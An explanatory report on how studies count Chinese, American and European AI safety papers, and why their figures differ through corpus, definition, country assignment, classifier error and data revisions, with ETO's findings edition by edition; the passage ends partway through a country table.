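# Counting Chinese and Western AI safety papers: what the published studies find and why they differ

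## What a count of AI safety papers measures

AI safety research aims to make artificial intelligence systems work as intended, with few harmful side effects. Several organisations have tried to measure how much of the published research comes from the United States, China, Europe and elsewhere. They use bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. They collect the records of many papers, select those on AI safety, look up where the authors work, and count the papers from each place.

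The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, publishes such counts on a public dashboard called the Research Almanac. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, compiles lists of Chinese safety papers for its reports on AI safety in China. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI) publishes the AI Index, a yearly statistical report. A few think tanks have counted papers in single areas of safety.

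The published studies report different figures, and a percentage alone doesn't explain why. Every count depends on four choices: which collection of papers to search, what to treat as safety, how to assign a paper to a country, and which total to divide by to calculate a share.

### The corpus

A study's corpus is the collection of papers it counts from. ETO built its own, the Merged Academic Corpus, which has records of over 270 million scholarly articles, according to Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025). Stanford HAI uses OpenAlex, an open catalogue of papers, authors and institutions. The US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics used a narrower corpus for *AI articles, by selected country*, made up of selected conference proceedings and peer-reviewed journals from Scopus, a commercial database. That corpus leaves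 out preprints, which researchers post online before or without peer review. Preprint platforms supplied about a quarter of OpenAlex's AI publications from 2024.

The size of this effect is easiest to see in counts of all AI papers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total for 2024 at about 258,000. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports that a white paper by the Shanghai Institute of Scientific Intelligence, Fudan University and Nature Research Intelligence counted 273,900 from China alone that year. The AI Index's percentages imply roughly 46,000 for China, or about 147,000 if every paper of unknown origin were Chinese. The white paper concentrates on AI used in scientific research, while the AI Index is limited to computer science and English-language publications, so the two teams were probably counting rather different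 things as AI papers.

Language rules matter most for China's count. ETO's Almanac includes only articles with an English title or abstract, so it leaves out papers published solely in Chinese. The rule can also change between editions of what looks like one series. Our World in Data republishes AI paper counts from the Georgetown centre, and in 2025 it described them as covering English- and Chinese-language publications. Its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers only articles with an English title or abstract. Joining the two downloads into one trend line would mix two corpora.

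Paper counts omit unpublished research. This probably lowers the US count more than China's, at least for AI as a whole. Hung (2025) argues in *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* that American researchers have moved into company laboratories whose work is less likely to appear in OpenAlex.

### The definition of safety

ETO looked for broad AI safety research, which includes robustness, explainability and bias as well as alignment (getting a system to pursue what people intend). To find these papers, it trained a classifier, a model that predicts from a paper's text whether it belongs to a topic. Concordia AI collects only frontier AI safety research, meaning safety work on the most capable general-purpose models or on specialised models with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering. Yearly index reports group papers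 on fairness, privacy, transparency, security and safety under a third label, responsible AI research.

A paper on making a small image-recognition model resist doctored photographs is broad AI safety research but not frontier AI safety research. Concordia AI restricted its count to frontier research to get a clearly defined list, and it acknowledges that this excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models.

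The Chinese name of the field, 人工智能安全 (*rengong zhineng anquan*), adds another difficulty because its last two characters cover both "safety" and "security". Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) defines AI safety as concerning the broadly harmful consequences that AI systems could have through accidents or misuse, and AI security as concerning how to prevent people from attacking or compromising the systems themselves. Security includes the cybersecurity of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), data security, and the physical protection of the buildings where developers work. Concordia AI excludes security topics but keeps some that belong to both fields, such as the use of frontier models to mount cyberattacks and the robustness of those models against inputs designed to make them fail.

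Where the Chinese term is ambiguous, Concordia AI translates it as "AI safety/security". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI in his newsletter ChinAI, does the same in *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, his translation of a report by a Chinese state research institute.

人工智能安全 can mean either AI safety or AI security, so how a study translates it affects the count. A search for the Chinese term may well find a Chinese paper on preventing the theft of model weights. Whether an English-language search finds the same paper depends on which English word its abstract uses. Whether the paper then counts depends on the study's definition, since ETO's includes security and Concordia AI's does not. A study that translated every use of 人工智能安全 as "AI safety" would count a good deal of data security and cybersecurity work as Chinese AI safety research. A study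 that searched only for the English phrase "AI safety" could miss Chinese papers on robustness that use the word "security" instead.

### The country of a paper

All the large counts assign papers to countries by affiliation, the organisation an author lists on the paper, rather than by nationality. A Chinese citizen at Stanford therefore counts towards the United States. When a record isn't explicit, OpenAlex sometimes infers an author's affiliation from their most recent publications.

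Counts also depend on how papers are assigned to countries. Stanford HAI lists Hong Kong separately from China. Concordia AI counted a ByteDance team among its key Chinese research groups, although the people who did the relevant safety work were in the United States. A count by place of work would have classed those papers as American.

A paper with authors in several countries can be credited by whole or fractional counting. Whole counting gives each country with at least one author credit for a full paper. Fractional counting divides the credit for one paper among the countries in proportion to their number of authors. If a paper has two US authors and one Chinese author, whole counting gives each country 1, while fractional counting gives the United States 2/3 and China 1/3. The US-to-China ratio for this paper is 1 under whole counting and 2 under fractional counting.

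If a paper has *n* authors and *a* of them are in a given country, whole counting adds 1 to that country's total whenever *a* is above zero, while fractional counting adds *a*/*n*. Because *a*/*n* never exceeds 1, a country's whole count is at least as large as its fractional count, and the gap widens as its researchers write more papers with foreign co-authors.

In a hypothetical field of twenty papers, ten have only American authors, five have only Chinese authors, and five have two American authors and one Chinese author each. Whole counting gives the United States 15 papers and China 10, a ratio of 1.5. Fractional counting of the same papers gives 13.3 and 6.7, a ratio of 2. The whole-count shares, 75% and 50%, add up to 125% because each joint paper counts once for each country.

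ETO and Stanford HAI both use whole counting, while Hung uses fractional counting with data from the OECD's AI observatory. Neither rule is the correct one, because they measure different things. A whole count measures how many papers people in a country contributed to, while a fractional count comes closer to measuring how much of the work they did, assuming every author contributed equally. As Hung concedes, fractional counting also has a problem with researchers who hold posts in two countries, because the credit depends on how the database recorded them.

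### The denominator

A global share is a country's papers as a percentage of all papers counted, and that total normally includes papers with no recorded country. In Stanford HAI's data, publications with no recorded country jumped to 39.3% of all AI publications in 2024, which the AI Index team attributes to changes in the database's records. China's share that year was 17.8% and the US share was 7.3%.

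Leave the unknown papers out and the same data give China about 29% and the United States 12%. Hung, who also works from OpenAlex, but with country shares that add up to 100%, has China at 33.1% for 2024. So the AI Index's 17.8% and Hung's 33.1% look like a serious disagreement about China, and most of it disappears with the unknown papers. (What remains could come from fractional counting or from the two studies' different ways of recognising an AI paper.)

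The unknown group also makes trends harder to interpret. The US share in the AI Index fell by three percentage points in 2024, the same year the unknown share jumped, so missing records may account for some of the fall.

This problem only partly affects the US-to-China ratio, because the denominator cancels. The ratio will still be inaccurate if affiliations are missing from the database more often for one country's authors than for the other's.

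### The baseline: all AI papers

A country's share of the world's AI safety papers is best judged against its share of all AI papers. Writing 20% of the safety papers is a lot for a country that writes 5% of all AI papers, but rather little for one that writes 40%. The two can be compared by dividing the safety share by the overall share. A result of 1 means that safety makes up the same portion of the country's AI research as it does worldwide, and a result below 1 means a smaller portion.

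A country's share of AI safety papers and its share of all AI papers have to come from the same corpus and use the same counting rule. For the most recent general picture, the AI Index covers English-language AI publications in OpenAlex from 2013 to 2024. ETO's own count of all AI articles is a better baseline for its safety figures because both draw on the same corpus. The choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion. For example, a hypothetical 20% share of safety papers for China would be 0.8 times its 25% share of all AI articles in ETO's count, but 1.1 times its 17.8% share in the AI Index.

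| Count of all AI papers | Years | China, all papers | US, all papers | China, highly cited | US, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI | 2024 | 17.8% | 7.3% | 41 of the top 100 | 46 of the top 100 |
| ETO, current edition | 2019–2024 | 25% | 14% | 33% of the top tenth | 24% of the top tenth |
| ETO, earlier edition | 2017–2022 | 25% | 18% | 31% of the top tenth | 36% of the top tenth |
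| Hung | 2025, provisional | 35.9% | 12.0% | about 48% | about 13–14% |

China publishes more AI papers than the United States in every row. The ratio is about 1.8 in ETO's current edition (459,932 articles against 261,681), 2.4 in the AI Index and 3 in Hung's data. The gap is also widening. Between 2019 and 2024, ETO's count of Chinese AI articles grew by 119%, while its count of American ones grew by 35%.

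Which country leads in highly cited papers depends on the citation cutoff. China now leads in ETO's count, which covers the most-cited 10% of each year's articles. Stanford HAI counts only the 100 most-cited publications of each year, which in 2024 was roughly one paper in 2,600. The United States was still slightly ahead on that list in 2024, though its number had fallen from 64 in 2021 while China's had risen from 33. The American lead seems to remain mainly among the most-cited papers of all. The 2024 list may still change as recent papers receive more citations.

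The two ETO rows come from different editions of ETO's *The state of global AI research*. The United States had 36% of top-cited AI articles in the earlier edition and has 24% in the current one. Each edition covers six years, and four of those years are the same in both, so it is hard to explain a drop of twelve points by the two years that changed. ETO also improved its data on authors' affiliations between the editions, as its *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* explains. Part of the apparent American decline is therefore likely to come from changes in the data.

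### The exercises side by side

ETO has published three rounds of safety figures, first in *The state of global AI safety research*, then in *Still a drop in the bucket*, and most recently in the updated Almanac. Concordia AI released a new edition of its report in July 2026, which it announced in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, but the table describes the Spring 2024 edition. The table omits the think-tank studies, which each cover one area of safety, and includes Hung's study and the AI Index's general count as baselines.

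| Maker | Corpus | Definition | Years covered | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | Merged Academic Corpus, articles with an English title or abstract | Broad AI safety research | 2017–2022, 2018–2023 and 2019–2024, by edition | Several |
| Concordia AI | Hand-collected papers and preprints with a substantial Chinese contribution | Frontier AI safety research | April 2023 to May 2024 | China only |
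| Stanford HAI | OpenAlex, English-language publications in computer science | All AI research (baseline) | 2013–2024 | Several |
| Hung | OpenAlex, through the OECD's AI observatory | All AI research (baseline) | 2000–2025 | Several |

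## How the Emerging Technology Observatory identifies and assigns safety papers

ETO's count is the only one in the table above that covers broad AI safety research in several countries. ETO's staff read only a small sample of the papers. Software does the rest in steps, and a paper that drops out at any step isn't counted. The software starts with the whole corpus and keeps the papers that have an English title or abstract. It narrows these to papers on AI, then to papers on AI safety, and finally looks up the authors' countries.

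### The corpus and the English filter

ETO's *Documentation* for the Merged Academic Corpus lists five sources: The Lens (a commercial database), OpenAlex, Semantic Scholar, the preprint platform arXiv, and Papers with Code, a site for machine learning papers. The same paper often appears in several of them, so ETO merges two records if they match on any two of title, abstract, reference list and DOI (a permanent identifier), or on one of these plus the year or the authors' surnames. The merged record takes the earliest year, so a 2022 preprint that a conference published in 2023 counts once, in 2022.

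The sources have changed over time. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) listed six, including the commercial database Web of Science. A bigger change for China is that the sources no longer include China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese-language research. ETO's parent, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explained in *Counting AI Research* that it had included CNKI to get a broader view of the field. ETO reports that it and many other organisations outside China have lost access to China-based journals that earlier versions of the corpus covered better.

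This loss is one reason to leave out papers with only Chinese text, since a count of those that remained would be patchy. The other is that ETO's classifiers work on English text. A paper written in Chinese still qualifies if it has an English abstract. When Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023), in *Identifying AI Research*, ran the AI classifier on an earlier version of the corpus, 19% of the papers it selected also had a title or abstract in Chinese.

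Data for the most recent years are incomplete for every country because the sources take time to add new papers. ETO's rule of thumb is that the latest two years may have material gaps, so a growth rate calculated through the latest year can be too low.

### The AI filter

ETO trained its AI classifier on arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags. The classifier is a version of SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers. It predicts from a title and abstract whether a paper is about AI. ETO also runs models for computer vision, language processing and robotics, and counts as AI any paper they select.

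The precision of such a filter is the percentage of its selected papers that belong to the topic, and its recall is the percentage of papers on the topic that it selects. Schoeberl and colleagues measured 89% precision and 87% recall on arXiv papers. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) got nearly the same scores, with 87% precision and 88% recall.

The AI filter's recall fell to 81% on papers from top AI conferences. It missed *Differentially Private Data Release for Data Mining*, for example, which is about publishing data without exposing individuals. That miss makes little difference to the safety count because ETO leaves out most privacy research anyway, but missing a robustness paper would lower the count.

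The choice of AI filter seems to affect China's share of AI papers much more than the American share. Schoeberl and colleagues tried four ways of finding AI papers in the same corpus. The American share was 13% or 14% each time, while China's ranged from 35% with citation clusters to 44% with a keyword search. The type of classifier ETO uses put China's share at 38%. Part of this range is due to language, because the keyword search included Chinese terms.

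### What ETO counts as safety

ETO counts a paper as AI safety research if its main subject is ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world use. The side effects have to follow directly from what a system does, so a paper on how AI might eventually destabilise governments wouldn't count.

Besides robustness, explainability, bias and alignment, the definition normally covers both the monitoring and control of AI systems and reward specification, which means getting a system to pursue goals that its developers have trouble stating exactly. ETO normally leaves out research agendas and most privacy-preserving machine learning. It is also less likely to count public policy research, because it usually concerns incentives for developers rather than how to build and deploy a safer system.

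Some of the dividing lines run between closely related topics:

| Normally counts | Normally doesn't count |
|---|---|
| Making an AI system resist malicious inputs | Using AI to detect intruders on a computer network |
| Building a specific standard of fairness into a system | Arguing about what fairness should mean |
| Reviewing the safety strengths and weaknesses of AI techniques | Polling AI researchers or counting their papers |
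| Governance measures that affect how a system performs | Public policy research (less likely to count, but not ruled out) |

ETO made the definition broad on purpose. The prominent groups of safety papers in ETO's first analysis included work on data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), gender bias and explainable machine learning.

ETO's rules are hard to apply because they can separate papers with similar charts and vocabulary. They exclude bibliometric studies, such as *AI safety: state of the field through quantitative lens* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which counted publications on AI safety. That paper's abstract mentions explainability, value alignment and technical AI safety, so a classifier that relies on such words could easily select it. ETO does count literature reviews, such as *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), which also charts publication trends.

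*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) is harder to classify. It examines OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models and checks which kinds of risk the company prioritises for evaluation. ETO includes governance measures that affect a system's side effects, which favours counting the paper, but an annotator who saw it as policy research could reasonably leave it out.

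*A Comprehensive Study on Artificial Intelligence Algorithms to Implement Safety* (2022) has both "artificial intelligence" and "safety" in its title, but it classifies research that uses AI as a tool for safety. Under ETO's rules, it shouldn't count as AI safety research if the safety problems exist independently of AI.

### Training the safety classifier

ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. Other CSET researchers marked 256 of them again without seeing the first answers, and agreed with them 75% of the time. This is only moderate agreement, since two people who each marked 30% of the papers as safety at random would agree on 58%.

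ETO then used weak supervision, in which many rough rules label papers that nobody has read. The process ran as follows:

1. ETO added 15,000 unmarked AI papers to the 2,806. It set aside 15% of the total for writing rules and 15% for testing, and kept 70% for training.
2. It wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 look for keywords, text patterns or dates, and 14 use groups of papers with similar wording. A hypothetical rule might label any paper with "adversarial example" in its abstract as safety.
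3. It kept only rules with at least 74% precision, meaning that at least 74 of every 100 papers a rule labelled had the right label.
4. Software combined the rules' votes into one "weak" label for each paper. In the papers ETO used for writing rules, 99% got at least one vote and the average was about five. The rules contradicted each other on roughly one paper in ten.
5. ETO trained a classifier on the weak labels and tested it against the staff's own answers.

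The finished classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. That means about 27 of every 100 papers it selected weren't safety papers in the staff's judgement, and it missed about 20 of every 100 that were. These scores are approximate, because the test set included only about 420 staff-marked papers if ETO split them in the same proportions as the rest.

### What the errors could do to a country's count

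For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 11,829 American and 6,772 Chinese safety articles. If the classifier's scores applied equally to both countries, the true number would be the count multiplied by precision and divided by recall:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Articles selected | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Genuine safety articles among them | about 8,650 | about 4,950 |
| Safety articles missed | about 2,190 | about 1,250 |
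| Estimated true number | about 10,840 | about 6,200 |

Both counts fall by 8%, so the US-to-China ratio stays at 1.75. Errors of the same proportion in both countries therefore have little effect on a comparison.

Errors affect the ratio more when their rates differ between countries. If the classifier found only 70% of Chinese safety papers, perhaps because their abstracts use different terms, correcting for this would raise the Chinese total to about 7,070 and lower the ratio to 1.5. ETO reports its scores for all countries together, so nobody can tell from them whether the error rates differ.

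False positives are the larger worry, because precision falls when safety papers are rarer in the material. ETO's scores, which include an average over safety and non-safety papers, imply that about 31% of the test papers were safety papers. In the Almanac, safety papers are about 3% of AI articles, or roughly 56,000 of 1.84 million.

In the test set, the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the non-safety papers. The same error rate across the corpus would produce over 230,000 false positives, about four times the Almanac's safety total. So the real rate must be far lower, presumably because most AI papers are easier to rule out than the ones ETO chose for annotation. But even if the classifier wrongly selected only 1% of ordinary AI papers, about a third of the Almanac's safety articles would be false positives, and at 2% nearly two thirds would be.

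China publishes many more AI papers than the United States, so it has more non-safety papers that the classifier could select by mistake. If the 73.1% precision holds worldwide and the false positives are spread evenly across all non-safety AI papers, China's count includes about 3,900 false positives and the American count about 2,100. Removing them would leave roughly 2,900 Chinese and 9,700 American papers, raising the American-to-Chinese ratio from 1.75 to 3.3.

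That is probably an extreme case, since false positives are likely to cluster in subjects close to safety rather than spread evenly. Still, false positives may make China's count too high, whereas the best-known problem with ETO's data, missing Chinese-language papers, makes it too low.

The AI filter also misses some safety papers. If it misses 13% of them and the safety classifier misses 20% of the rest, the two together find about 70%.

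### Assigning papers to countries

ETO matches the text of each author's affiliation to an organisation. If the organisation has an entry in the Research Organization Registry, a public list of research institutions, ETO uses the country given there. Otherwise ETO uses its own model to try to identify the country. ETO uses the affiliation listed on each paper, so if a researcher moves from Beijing to Boston, their earlier papers count towards China and their later ones towards the United States.

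ETO then assigns papers to countries by whole counting. In its example, a paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. *Studying Tech Competition through Research Output* explains that CSET chose this rule because it can't observe how much each co-author contributed. Papers written jointly by American and Chinese researchers therefore count in both countries' totals. In 2021, such papers made up 28% of highly cited American AI papers and about 17% of highly cited Chinese ones.

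ETO, too, includes papers with no recorded affiliation in its total but doesn't assign them to any country. Schoeberl and colleagues found no country for 18% of the AI papers their classifier selected, and for 35% of papers on arXiv. If 18% of the current safety articles had no country, the American share would rise from 21% of all papers to 26% of those with a country, and China's would rise from 12% to 15%.

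ETO warns against using the Almanac to judge which country is ahead. CSET gives several reasons for caution about such comparisons, including that companies and militaries often don't publish their work and that the choice of method can change which country leads. For example, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, found that China produced more highly cited machine learning papers than the United States. CSET later ran a similar comparison for 2018 to 2022 with its own corpus and counting rule, and found the United States ahead.

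### Recounting with the OpenAlex overlay

ETO can't publish its full corpus because some of the data is under commercial licence, but it releases its classifiers' results for OpenAlex records in a free file called the Emerging Technology Overlay. CSET (2026) published version 5.17.0 in May 2026. For each record, the file gives the detected language of the title and abstract, and whether ETO's models classed the paper as AI, AI safety or one of several other topics.

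An outsider can join this file to OpenAlex's data on authors, dates and citations, and then change most of the counting rules, for example by using fractional counting, adding Hong Kong to China, leaving out papers with no recorded country or choosing a stricter citation cutoff. They could also test the classifier by reading a random sample of the American and Chinese papers it selected. A few hundred from each country would give a fair estimate of precision for both and show whether false positives inflate China's count.

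The definition of a safety paper is harder to change. According to ETO's *Documentation* for the overlay, each safety label is true, false or blank. Without a score, nobody can make the classifier stricter, and counting only alignment papers would require a new classifier or reading many of the papers. A blank means ETO never ran the safety classifier on the paper, because the paper had no English text or the AI filter had rejected it.

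A recount also won't match the Almanac exactly, because ETO's corpus has sources besides OpenAlex and ETO cleans the affiliations itself. OpenAlex's own affiliations are often missing or wrong. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, report that a search for one French engineering school found 93% of its papers, but 24% of the results belonged to other institutions.

OpenAlex's records are especially poor for Chinese-language journals. *Beyond openness* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) examined OpenAlex's articles from leading Chinese-language journals and found that only 44% had a linked institution. OpenAlex had also labelled 92% of the articles with a language label as English, a problem it has since reduced. The overlay's own language labels can be used instead, but they can't supply a missing affiliation. If Chinese safety papers lack a country more often than American ones, a recount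 from OpenAlex will overstate the American lead.

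## What the Emerging Technology Observatory found, edition by edition

All three editions of ETO's count put the United States first in broad AI safety research and China second, but the American lead has shrunk with each new edition. The US-to-China ratio was about 3.3 for articles from 2017 to 2022 and 1.75 for articles from 2019 to 2024. The ratio fell partly because the research changed and partly because ETO's data changed.

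The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) published its 2017–2022 figures in a blog post in April 2024 and its 2018–2023 figures in another in April 2025. Both posts give percentages and rounded totals. ETO's *Research Almanac*, last updated in August 2026, has exact country counts for 2019–2024. In the table, "about" marks a number worked out from rounded figures.

| | 2017–2022 | 2018–2023 | 2019–2024 |
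|---|---|---|---|
| All safety articles | about 30,000 | about 45,000 | about 56,000 |
| US share | 40% | 30% | 21% |
| China's share | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Europe's share | 19% | 18% | by country only |
| US articles | about 12,000 | about 13,500 | 11,829 |
| Chinese articles | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | 6,772 |
| US-to-China ratio | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.75 |
| US share, top-cited articles | 58% | 44% | 30% |
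| China's share, top-cited articles | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Europe's share, top-cited articles | 15% | 17% | by country only |
| US-to-China ratio, top-cited articles | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.8 |

The Almanac's 2019–2024 table lists European countries separately. Germany has 5% of safety articles, the United Kingdom 4%, and France and Italy 2% each. Their sum wouldn't be comparable with the earlier European shares, because a paper with both German and French authors would count twice.

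In the current edition, the United States leads in top-cited safety articles almost entirely because it publishes more safety articles. It has 1,643 top-cited safety articles, or 13.9% of its total, while China has 916, or 13.5%. A Chinese safety article is about as likely as an American one to reach the top tenth by citations. For AI research as a whole, the gap between the top-cited shares is wider, at 16.4% for American articles and 13.0% for Chinese ones.

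American safety articles have more citations on average, 48.1 compared with 35.5 for Chinese articles. Age probably explains part of this difference, since China's output has grown faster and more of its articles are recent. The top-cited measure avoids this problem because it compares each article only with others from the same year. Even within the top-cited group, American articles average 235 citations and Chinese articles 172.

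### The leading organisations and companies

Carnegie Mellon University has the most safety articles in the current edition, and Tsinghua University in Beijing has the most top-cited ones.

| Organisation | Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Top-cited articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | US | 646 | 126 |
| Tsinghua University | China | 588 | 145 |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | China | 494 | 83 |
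| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | US | 452 | 86 |
| Stanford University | US | 445 | 93 |
| University of California, Berkeley | US | 412 | 87 |
| Google | US | 363 | 119 |
| Georgia Institute of Technology | US | 358 | 73 or fewer |
| Technical University of Munich | Germany | 340 | 73 or fewer |
| Microsoft | US | 326 | 86 |

Tsinghua's first place depends on the citation cutoff. Its top-cited articles average 163 citations, while Carnegie Mellon's average 366 and Google's 540. A much stricter cutoff would probably put the American institutions back in front.

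The American lead is larger among companies than for the countries as a whole. Google and Microsoft have the most articles, followed by IBM with 241 and Amazon with 194. Tencent (162), Alibaba (125) and Baidu (76) are the three Chinese companies in the top ten, which also includes Meta, Bosch and Nvidia. The American companies in the top ten have 1,331 articles in total and the Chinese companies have 363, a ratio of 3.7.

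OpenAI and Anthropic aren't on the list, so ETO must have credited each with no more than the 76 articles it credited to Baidu. The count is a poor measure of how much safety work they do, because it leaves out company research that never becomes a paper and papers whose records don't name the company.

The rankings have changed a lot between editions. In the 2018–2023 edition, ETO ranked Google first, Carnegie Mellon second and Stanford third. Tsinghua, in fifth place, was the only non-American institution in the top ten. In the next edition, Tsinghua was second, the Chinese Academy of Sciences third and Google seventh.

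Google's fall is hard to explain by changes in research, because the two editions share five of their six years. If the data for those years had stayed the same, Carnegie Mellon would have had to gain at least 283 more articles than Google when 2024 replaced 2018. That is 44% of Carnegie Mellon's total for all six years. A change in how ETO's software groups organisations seems more likely. ETO says in its documentation that authors write "Google", "Google UK" or "Google Cloud Services", that its software doesn't always merge these variants, and that the corpus doesn't link parts of an organisation to their parent.

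### Why the American count fell

The US count has the same problem on a larger scale. It fell from about 13,500 articles in the 2018–2023 edition to 11,829 in the 2019–2024 edition. If the underlying data had not changed, the drop would mean that Americans published about 1,700 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. But the current edition shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the count.

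Rounding can't explain the drop. Even if ETO had rounded the total up from 42,500 to 45,000 and the US share up from 29.5% to 30%, the earlier US count would still have been over 12,500.

So some articles that counted as American in the earlier edition no longer do. If American output had grown steadily, replacing 2018 with 2024 would have added about 1,100 articles and brought the total to roughly 14,600. The actual count is about a fifth lower. ETO may have stopped finding a US affiliation on the dropped articles, stopped classifying them as safety research, or merged them with duplicates.

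An update to ETO's data may explain the drop. According to the change log in its documentation, ETO updated its underlying sources and its entity resolution model on 16 October 2025, between the two editions. The model matches the affiliation text on a paper to an organisation, and ETO says the update made its affiliation data more accurate. If the update caused the drop, the earlier American figures were too high and 21% is the better estimate.

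OpenAlex, one of the corpus's sources, also changed, releasing a rebuilt version in November 2025. Users then reported that fewer records had affiliation data, according to Jahn, who writes about publication data. OpenAlex announced in its *Q2 2026 Town Hall* (2026) that it had restored 23.9 million missing affiliation strings. ETO refreshed the Almanac a few months later, so its data may reflect the loss, the repair or some of each. ETO also uses other sources and does its own matching, which should reduce the effect.

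Whatever changed between editions seems to have affected safety articles more than AI articles in general. From the 2017–2022 edition to the 2019–2024 edition, the US count for all AI research rose from about 216,000 to 261,681, while the US safety count fell from about 12,000 to 11,829. But within the current edition, US safety research grew faster than US AI research overall.

The change log doesn't explain the earlier drop in the US share, from 40% to 30%. The only entry between those two editions, from December 2024, covers new subjects, which Emerging Technology Observatory's *New features* lists as large language models and chip design. It mentions no change to the safety classifier or to affiliations. The data could still have shifted without a logged update, because the sources feed new and revised records into the corpus every week.

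ETO described this decline as small. Its 2025 post says that among top-cited articles, American authors had dropped "a couple percentage points relative to European authors", and that the difference might not be meaningful. In the published figures, however, the US share of top-cited articles fell by 14 points, from 58% to 44%, while Europe's rose by two points. The US share of all safety articles fell by ten points. ETO may have been comparing the new figures with a recalculated version of the old ones. If so, most of the drop would be due to revised data rather than new research.

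### Why China's share stayed at 12%

ETO's count of Chinese AI safety articles has nearly doubled since the 2017–2022 edition, but China's share of the world total hasn't changed. The most likely reason is that a growing proportion of the articles in that total have no recorded country.

The posts and the Almanac's tables don't give the number of safety articles with no recorded country, but the country figures allow a rough estimate. The counts for the ten leading countries add up to about 31,800 safety articles, or 57% of the total, though the true figure is lower because joint articles are counted more than once. At least 24,000 articles therefore come from other countries or have no recorded country. Japan is tenth with 931, so it would take about 26 more countries publishing as much as Japan to account for them all, and thousands must lack a recorded country. The problem looks smaller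 for AI research as a whole, where the ten leading countries cover up to 70% of articles.

The number of articles with no recorded country probably jumped between the 2017–2022 and 2018–2023 editions. The world total rose by about 15,000. The United States gained about 1,500, China 1,800 and Europe 2,400, which leaves the other 9,300 or so to explain. India, Canada, Australia and Japan together have only about 5,900 safety articles in all of 2019–2024, so most of the 9,300 probably had no recorded country.

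Missing affiliations lower every country's measured share, so a share can look constant when it has actually risen. If, hypothetically, 10% of safety articles lacked a country in the 2017–2022 edition and 35% lack one now, China's share of articles with a known country would have risen from 13% to 18%, and the United States' share would have fallen from 44% to 32%.

The US-to-China ratio is a better guide to the trend than the shares because it doesn't depend on the world total. Missing affiliations could explain part of the ratio's fall but probably not all of it. To explain all of it, they would have to be far more common on American articles than on Chinese ones. Bringing the ratio back to 3.3 would take over 10,000 more American articles, even if no Chinese articles were added. Those American articles would be over two fifths of all the articles outside the ten countries' counts.

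### Growth within the current edition

The current edition includes growth figures for both countries, so the change can be measured without comparing editions. Between 2019 and 2024, the annual number of Chinese safety articles grew by 365%, to 4.65 times its 2019 level, and the American number grew by 66%, to 1.66 times its 2019 level. The ratio of American to Chinese articles in 2024 was therefore 36% of what it had been in 2019 (1.66 / 4.65 = 0.36).

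Estimating the yearly counts does require an assumption about those years. If a country's output grows by the same factor *g* every year, its six yearly counts add up to

N₂₀₁₉ × (1 + *g* + *g*² + *g*³ + *g*⁴ + *g*⁵),

where N₂₀₁₉ is the count for 2019. For the United States, *g*⁵ is 1.66, so *g* is about 1.107, or growth of 10.7% a year. For China, *g* is about 1.36. Setting the sums equal to 11,829 and 6,772 gives the following illustration. These are not ETO's own yearly figures, which the Almanac shows in charts.

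| Year | US articles | Chinese articles | US-to-China ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 1,510 | about 460 | 3.3 |
| 2020 | about 1,670 | about 620 | 2.7 |
| 2021 | about 1,850 | about 850 | 2.2 |
| 2022 | about 2,040 | about 1,150 | 1.8 |
| 2023 | about 2,260 | about 1,570 | 1.4 |
| 2024 | about 2,500 | about 2,100 | 1.2 |

On these numbers, China and the United States were close to level by 2024, although the United States was still well ahead in the six-year totals. Those totals give 2019 as much weight as 2024, so they are slow to reflect the change when one country is growing much faster than the other.

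The 2024 estimate depends on the assumption of a steady growth rate. If each country had instead added a constant number of articles every year, the United States would have published about 2,460 in 2024 and China about 1,860, a ratio of 1.3. If nearly all the growth had come in the final year, China would already have been ahead. Actual growth was probably uneven, since ETO reported an especially large jump worldwide in 2023.

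ETO warns that data for the latest two years may be incomplete. If Chinese records arrive later than American ones, the ratio for 2024 is too high. The classifier's false positives could have the opposite effect by inflating China's count, but they are unlikely to explain its 365% growth. Chinese AI articles as a whole grew by 119%, so false positives that rose in step with them would have grown by only about that much.

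### Safety as a part of each country's AI research

China accounts for 12% of the safety articles in the database, about half its 25% share of all AI articles. The same was true in the 2017–2022 edition, when ETO also put China's share of AI research at 25%. The United States' share of safety articles was 2.2 times its share of all AI articles in that edition and is 1.5 times now.

Countries can be compared by the share of their AI articles that are on safety. Worldwide, that share is about 3% in the current edition.

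| Country | Safety articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety as a percentage of AI articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 261,681 | 4.5% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 66,723 | 3.9% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 44,181 | 3.4% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 77,219 | 3.2% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% | 40,424 | 2.9% |
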